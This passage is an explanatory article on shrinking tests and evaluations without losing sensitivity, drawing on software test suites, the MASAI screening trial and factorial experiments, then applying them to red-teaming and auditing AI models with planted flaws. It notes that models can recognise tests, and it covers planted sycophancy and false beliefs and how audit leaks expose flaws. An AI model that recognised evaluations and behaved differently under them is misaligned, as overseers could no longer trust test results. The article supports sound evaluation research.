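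Planted faults were also a poor guide to which projects would miss the most real failures. The share of planted faults that a suite missed explained at most 25% of the variation in real misses, and only 2 to 3% when the researchers used the lower counts. The size of the cut explained up to 45%. The best predictor was how many real failures the same reduced suite would have missed in the past, which explained up to 57%, but Shi and colleagues still considered this too weak to rely on for most projects.

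The losses may have occurred because real mistakes differ from planted ones, which are small artificial changes to the code. Two tests can also run the same lines but check different results. It is less likely that the reduced suites simply went out of date, because the losses did not grow steadily after the cut.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because a few tests fail at random, which adds false failures to the record, and because programmers working with a smaller suite might have written different tests. But the direction is clear, and it matches what happened to short AI benchmarks when testers used weaker models' answers to choose the questions. In both cases, the items that were cut had looked redundant on the evidence available at the time.

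A suite containing only the tests that later failed would have been about 20% of the original size and would have missed no failures, but nobody could have known in advance which tests would fail.

### Breast screening with fewer human readings

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace much of the second reading. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual double reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

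Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*. If every mammogram had at least one human reading, that means almost nine in ten had only one. Screening in the AI group also found 29% more cancers, mainly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, without more false alarms.

Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (HealthDay, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers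 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

Those rates amount to about 82 and 93 cancers. The gap could easily be due to chance, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying the trial was not large enough to show that AI was better. Like SUMMIT, MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, and the less labor-intensive method passed.

The extra cancers detected should be interpreted more cautiously. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, standard reading had a sensitivity of 73.8%. With the 93 interval cancers, this implies that it found about 262 cancers. A 29% increase means that screening in the AI group found about 338, a sensitivity of roughly 80%.

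So screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been noticed in that time. Some may have become dangerous later, so finding them early could save lives. Others may never have caused harm, and treating them would be a drawback of the new method. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many were of each kind, but it is long enough to show that halving the number of readings for most scans did not cause a large increase in missed cancers.

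### What set the screening trial apart

The breast-screening trial removed human readings selectively. Mammograms with high risk scores still went to two radiologists, and those who read alone had the AI's markings to help them. The trial therefore supports replacing a second reader with this system, but not removing one without a replacement. The software methods were also meant to remove only what was redundant, but they put nothing in its place, and redundancy was measured by lines of code or planted faults. Mail audits narrowed the scope of the check itself.

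A cut that works in breast screening might fail in AI testing, even if it removed the same share of the work, because a tumour cannot change its behaviour when only one radiologist is looking. Industrial plants and taxpayers can respond to reduced checks, and auditors in Gujarat adjusted their reports to please the plants that paid them. In AI testing, developers can prepare for a test and models can recognise one. Cuts can also be unsafe when no one is trying to evade the checks, as with the reduced software test suites, which still missed many failures.

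The trial also measured whether the lower-workload method missed dangerous tumours more often, which the researchers could not have learned from workload and the number of cancers found. Follow-up shows when a cut has done damage, though it does not make the cut harmless. In Gujarat, backchecks may also have prevented false reports, because auditors who expected them had a reason to report honestly.

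Follow-up on this scale is hard to repeat with AI models. Only about 175 interval cancers occurred among nearly 106,000 women, and a leading developer releases only a handful of models a year. A developer that waited for missed dangers to appear in released models would have too few cases to compare two versions of a test, and each case could cause serious harm.

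## How to test which parts matter

A developer can plant known flaws in models, run the full and reduced versions of an evaluation on them, and count how many flaws each version detects. This way, it doesn't have to wait for real dangers to appear. The results are useful only if the developer chooses the versions and flaws well.

### Removing one part at a time

The simplest experiment, called ablation, is to remove one part of the full test, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether it gets worse. Ablation works well if each part contributes independently.

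Testing parts by removing them one at a time gives misleading results when one part can substitute for another. Suppose human experts and an automated attacker find the same ten flaws. Removing either one loses nothing, because the other still finds all ten. A developer who tests each removal separately may then drop both and miss all ten flaws.

Starting from a bare version and adding one part at a time can miss parts that work only in combination, because each looks useless by itself. Innovations for Poverty Action's *A Practical Guide to Designing Scalable Evaluations* describes an agricultural programme in Liberian schools that combined lessons, demonstration farms and projects at home. Pupils learned more only when the programme also involved their parents, a part that had seemed optional.

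In 1996, Jacobson and Dobson, in *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression*, and their colleagues took a whole therapy apart. They randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to one of three treatments:

- Behavioural activation alone, the therapy that SUMMIT's nurses and midwives later delivered.
- Behavioural activation plus training in how to change negative automatic thoughts.
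- Full cognitive therapy, which also works on the deeper beliefs behind those thoughts.

None of the three did significantly better than the others. Some observers concluded that behavioural activation was enough and that therapists could drop the other two parts.

Watkins and Newbold (2020), in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, explain why the trial could not settle this. Every patient received behavioural activation, so the trial could not show whether it had any effect, or what work on thoughts would achieve without it. Detecting the smallest difference that matters to patients also takes about 274 people per group. The trial had 50 per group, which gave it only about a 22% chance of detecting that difference.

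The cut may still have been a good one. *Efficacy and moderators of cognitive therapy versus behavioural activation* cites a later, adequately sized trial in which behavioural activation was non-inferior to cognitive therapy.

### Switching parts on and off together

A factorial experiment tests combinations of parts. Three parts that can each be on or off have eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2), and the 1996 trial used three of those eight combinations. Four parts have 16.

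Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, ran all 16 combinations of four parts in an AI system that answers questions about long documents:

- Section expansion adds neighbouring passages to the ones the system has found.
- Agentic search splits a question into smaller ones and searches for each.
- Contents lookup uses a document's table of contents to find relevant sections.
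- The answer check looks for anything the answer has left out, then searches again.

Each combination answered the same 24 questions with two different models, and an AI grader scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores:

| | Neither search part | Section expansion | Agentic search | Both search parts | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lookup, no check | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.77 | 3.695 |
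| Contents lookup | 3.90 | 3.90 | 4.09 | 4.11 | 4.000 |
| Answer check | 4.31 | 4.16 | 4.04 | 4.30 | 4.203 |
| Lookup and check | 4.29 | 4.09 | 4.34 | 4.35 | 4.268 |

A part's main effect is the average score with it minus the average score without it, across all combinations of the other parts. The eight combinations with the answer check average 4.24 and the eight without it average 3.85, so its main effect is 0.39 points.

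An interaction measures how far one part's effect depends on another. Contents lookup adds 0.305 points without the answer check (4.000 − 3.695), but only 0.065 with it (4.268 − 4.203). By convention, the interaction is half the difference between those effects:

(0.065 − 0.305) / 2 = −0.12

The minus sign means that the two parts partly substitute for each other.

Removing one part at a time from the full system would have led to different conclusions. The score falls by 0.26 without agentic search, 0.24 without the answer check and 0.05 without contents lookup. Agentic search would have looked like the most valuable part, although its main effect is only 0.12 and could be due to chance. Contents lookup helps a good deal when there is no answer check, but this test would have made it look almost worthless.

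Part of the problem is noise, because each single removal compares only two of the 16 combinations, with about 48 runs each. A main effect compares about 380 runs with the part on to about 380 with it off. The researcher can reuse the same runs for all four parts by regrouping them. Each of the other parts is on in half of the runs in each group, so their main effects cancel out.

Testing the four parts in separate experiments would take four times as many runs as testing them in one factorial experiment with the same precision. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*, the plan for a factorial trial with five parts, compares the 512 people needed for that trial with the 2,560 needed for five separate trials.

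These savings apply to main effects. Detecting an interaction, which is a difference between two effects, takes about four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. Chong treats the overlap between lookup and checking as only suggestive. It was the only one of 11 interactions whose 95% interval excluded zero, and it shrank when other AI models graded the answers.

Researchers can also run a chosen fraction of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used eight of 16, chosen so that no interaction between two parts could be mistaken for the effect of a single part. However, some interactions could not be told apart from one another. The eight also left out the combination that the researchers expected to be best, so they had to add it.

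The method suits red-teaming too. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five prompt features to measure how each feature affects a model's accuracy and its deference to the user.

If the parts of a test work independently, and the test flags a model whenever any part does, testers don't need a separate run for each combination of parts. They can run every part once on each flawed model, record which parts found the flaw, and work out what any combination would have found. They need a factorial experiment when the parts affect one another, for example when experts build on an automated attacker's results.

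### What a weight-loss programme could drop

The multiphase optimization strategy, associated with the methodologist Linda Collins, applies factorial experiments to programmes that cost too much to offer widely. Researchers estimate what each part contributes, choose the best package within a budget, and test it in a new trial.

Spring, Pfammatter and colleagues used this approach in the Opt-IN study, reported in *A Factorial Experiment to Optimize Remotely Delivered Behavioral Treatment for Obesity* (2020). They wanted the treatment package that produced the most weight loss for $500 or less per person. All 562 participants received an app, personal goals, online lessons and at least 12 coaching calls. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the 32 possible combinations of five additions.

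The table gives each addition's main effect on weight loss after six months, calculated from the study's statistical model:

| Addition | Extra cost per person | Extra weight loss | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 more coaching calls | $126 | −0.2 kg | −1.1 to 0.6 kg |
| Training for a supportive friend | $90 | 0.9 kg | 0.0 to 1.7 kg |
| Recommended meal replacements | $33 | −0.2 kg | −1.1 to 0.6 kg |
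| Text messages | $26 | −0.2 kg | −1.0 to 0.7 kg |
| Progress reports to the person's doctor | $13 | 0.0 kg | −0.8 to 0.9 kg |

Spring and colleagues dropped the extra calls, the meal replacements and the texts. The case against the extra calls is the most useful, because they were the most expensive addition and probably added no more than 0.6 kg of weight loss. The chosen package cost $427, compared with $612 for the full package, and had a predicted weight loss of 6.1 kg.

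The researchers kept the doctors' reports because people seemed to lose more weight when the reports accompanied the friend's training and there were no texts. This evidence is weaker because the researchers examined 26 interactions and counted any effect with a *p*-value below 0.10 as important. Four interactions qualified, but chance alone would produce two or three.

The cheapest package, with no additions, cost $324 and was predicted to produce a weight loss of 5.2 kg. Spring and colleagues stress that these predictions need to be tested in a separate trial. *The EVO study* describes a trial of whether a cheaper package from this research is non-inferior to the standard Diabetes Prevention Program.

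### Showing that a cheaper version is good enough

In a non-inferiority test, as in SUMMIT and MASAI, the tester accepts the scaled-down version only if the results rule out a loss larger than the allowed margin.

If both versions have a true sensitivity of *p* and the margin is *M*, the number of flaws that each version needs is about:

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *M*²

The 1.96 allows at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a version that is worse by the full margin, and the 0.84 gives an equally good version an 80% chance of passing. If sensitivity is 80%, each version must be tested on about 250 independent flaws for a margin of 10 percentage points, about 1,000 for 5 points, and about 6,300 for 2 points.

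With 250 flaws per version, the margin of error on the difference in detection rates is about 7 percentage points. The reduced version therefore passes only if its detection rate is at most about 3 points below the full version's.

Using the same flaws for both versions takes fewer, because what matters is how often the versions disagree. If they disagree on a share *D* of the flaws but are equally good overall, the number needed is about:

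*n* = *D* × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *M*²

If the versions disagree on 15% of flaws and the margin is 10 points, the test needs about 118 flaws in total. Human attackers would remember a flaw they had already found, so each version needs its own team.

The developer should set the margin, the largest drop in sensitivity it will allow in the scaled-down version, by how much harm it is willing to accept, not by how many flaws its budget lets it test. A 10-point drop in sensitivity from 80% to 70% raises the number of missed flaws by half, and one from 95% to 85% triples it. The margin should also be much smaller than the full version's advantage over the cheapest alternative. If a fixed list of old attacks already finds 72% of the flaws and the full version finds 80%, a 10-point margin would let a version no better than the list pass.

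Developers sometimes skip all this and report that a small study found "no significant difference". Suppose the full version detects 16 of 20 flaws and the reduced version detects 12 of another 20. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 8 percentage points to a loss of 48. A study this small would fail to detect a true 20-point loss about three times in four.

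Sloppy work normally makes it harder to show that a treatment is effective, but it can help a scaled-down version pass a non-inferiority test. If the flaws they are looking for are so obvious that both versions find nearly all of them, or so obscure that both find almost none, the versions will look equal. The tester should check that the full version performs about as well as expected before trusting the comparison.

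Small losses also add up unnoticed unless the tester compares every new version with the original full test. If a team shortens its test every year and each version's sensitivity is 3 percentage points lower than the last, no single step exceeds a 5-point margin, but after five years sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 65%.

### Choosing and hiding planted flaws

The main reason for planting flaws on purpose, given in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), is that researchers often don't know the truth about a model when its misbehaviour arises naturally, so they can't tell what a test missed.

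Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, show how to test carefully which parts matter. They wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra could find faults in models that predict how patients fare after a stroke. They trained eight models on real patient data and made 24 copies, each with one flaw: a predicted risk that was too low for some group of patients, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off.

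A program chose the details of each flaw at random. The researchers mixed the flawed models with the clean ones under random names, and they set the answer key and marking rules before the first run. The auditor could only request predictions.

Liu and Yang had to hide the flaws carefully. Before the runs began, they noticed that the tool's error messages revealed which layer of code contained the flaw, and they removed the leak. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a similar problem in language models trained to believe false facts. Asking the models whether they held any surprising beliefs often exposed the false fact, because of quirks in the training documents. A test that relied on this trick would score well on flaws planted this way but might find no others.

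The people who design the reduced version should not know the flaws either. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of AuditBench's 56 models for developing their auditing tools. This is good practice, but their published success rates include those 12 models.

Flaws should vary in kind, size and method of planting, since AuditBench's results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each behaviour into the model. Liu and Yang's auditor missed only the smallest reversal, so a set containing only large flaws would have hidden this weakness.

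The set also needs clean models, because a test that raised an alarm about everything would detect every flaw and still be useless. On the flawed models, the auditor almost always listed the planted flaw first, but it also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. Across all the models, 15% of the reports the researchers could check described something that was not there.

### Why repeated runs are not new cases

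Liu and Yang's auditor examined each flawed model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But the three runs on a model always agreed, so the adjustment for related trials described earlier gives:

72 / (1 + (3 − 1) × 1) = 24

The results provide as much evidence as 24 independent cases. The detection rate is still 96%, but its 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%, compared with about 88% to 99% for 72 independent cases.

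AuditBench ran 16 audits of each of its 56 models with each tool, or 896 audits per tool. Those models share only 14 behaviours, so the number of independent cases may be closer to 14 than to 896. More runs help to measure how reliably a test finds a particular flaw, but measuring how many kinds of flaw it can find requires trying it on new ones.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws can be a poor guide to real ones, as they were in the software projects that Shi and colleagues studied. Liu and Yang planted large flaws and told the auditor which three kinds of problem to look for. A simple script written to look for those three kinds found all 24 flaws.

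Flaws that arise as a side effect of training may be closer to natural ones. In one example from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the training data contains only conversations in which the user is right and the model agrees. The flaw appears if the model also agrees with users who are wrong, even though the data contains no examples of that behaviour.

A developer can also use its own past models. If it has kept copies from before it fixed a serious problem, it can check whether each version of a test would have found that problem. Although these cases are few and their discovery depended on earlier tests, they involve real problems.

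Because of this uncertainty, a test that detects 80% of planted flaws does not necessarily find 80% of real ones. Comparing two versions of a test on the same flaws is safer, though the software results show that this comparison can also fail.

### A worked protocol for red-teaming

In this invented example, a developer wants to make its red-teaming programme cheaper. Before any run, it writes down the whole plan, including its decision rule.

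The programme has four parts that might be cut, and running each at its full or reduced setting gives 16 combinations. The developer plants 160 different flaws, each in its own copy of a model, and assigns ten at random to each combination. It also mixes in copies with no planted flaw. An outside group chooses the flaws, and the attackers don't know which copies have one.

| Part | Full setting | Reduced setting | Found with full setting | Found with reduced setting | Saving per model |
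|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert attackers | Five days | One day | 59 of 80 | 54 of 80 | $20,000 |
| Automated attacker | Adaptive | Fixed list | 67 of 80 | 46 of 80 | $3,000 |
| Conversations | Many messages | One message | 64 of 80 | 49 of 80 | $1,000 |
| Knowledge of the defence | Full | None | 58 of 80 | 55 of 80 | $500 |

Each difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. The adaptive attacker and the long conversations clearly matter. Knowledge of the defence might not matter, but removing it saves little. The experts' extra four days are the obvious candidate for cutting, because they account for most of the cost and found few additional flaws.

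Before going further, the developer checks whether the experts' time matters more without the adaptive attacker:

| | Experts for five days | Experts for one day |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attacker | 34 of 40 (85%) | 33 of 40 (83%) |
| Fixed list | 25 of 40 (63%) | 21 of 40 (53%) |

The adaptive attacker seems to do some of the experts' work, though the numbers are too small to be sure. The developer should therefore not cut both.

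It now compares the full version with one that differs only in the experts' time. The margin is 10 points, measured against the original programme. Two separate teams attack each of 120 new flawed models, one team per version. The developer will accept the cut only if it meets three conditions:

- The upper limit of the loss in sensitivity is below 10 points.
- Of the flaws marked as severe, the reduced version misses no more than one that the full version finds.
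- The reduced version does not raise more false alarms on clean models.

The results are:

| | Reduced version finds the flaw | Reduced version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Full version finds the flaw | 90 | 9 |
| Full version misses it | 5 | 16 |

Of the 120 flaws, the full version finds 99 and the reduced version 95, a loss of 3.3 percentage points. The versions disagree on 14 flaws. The formula used earlier for comparing graders gives a standard error of 3.1 points, so the upper limit of the loss is about 9.4 points and the cut just meets the first condition.

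If the teams had attacked each model several times, the developer would have needed a statistical model that separates differences between flaws from differences between runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes one that also separates the effects of prompts and graders.

Three of the nine flaws that only the full version found were severe, so the cut fails the second condition. This could be due to chance, but the rule is deliberately cautious about severe harms. The developer therefore keeps the experts for five days on severe harms and one day on everything else. This mixed programme includes all the work in the version that met the margin, so it should find at least as many flaws.

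The experiment can't fully measure what experts contribute, because the planted flaws cover only known harms. A skilled attacker might have used the extra four days to discover a new one. The developer therefore runs the full programme on a random share of its models and records any new kinds of attack that testers find only in the longer sessions.

The developer also uses real incidents to test the reduced programme. Whenever a user, an outside researcher or its own monitoring finds a serious flaw in a released model, the developer gives a stored copy of that model to red-teamers who have not heard of the incident. Some use the full programme and others the reduced one. If those using the full programme find the flaw and those using the reduced one repeatedly miss it, the developer restores the missing part. Whatever the result, it adds the flaw to its set of test flaws.

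Finally, the developer repeats the comparison on each new generation of models, using new flaws. An average across generations can hide a trend. If the loss from the cut is 1 point on an old model, 3 on its successor and 8 on the newest, the average is only 4 points, but the loss on the next model may exceed the margin. The result for the strongest model should count most.

The main obstacle to this plan is that its two stages use 280 planted flaws, while AuditBench has only 56 models. Even if all 56 counted as independent, they would support a margin of only about 15 points, assuming the versions disagreed on 15% of them. Developers could reach a stricter margin sooner by pooling their planted flaws, as long as they kept the flaws secret from the people who design the tests.
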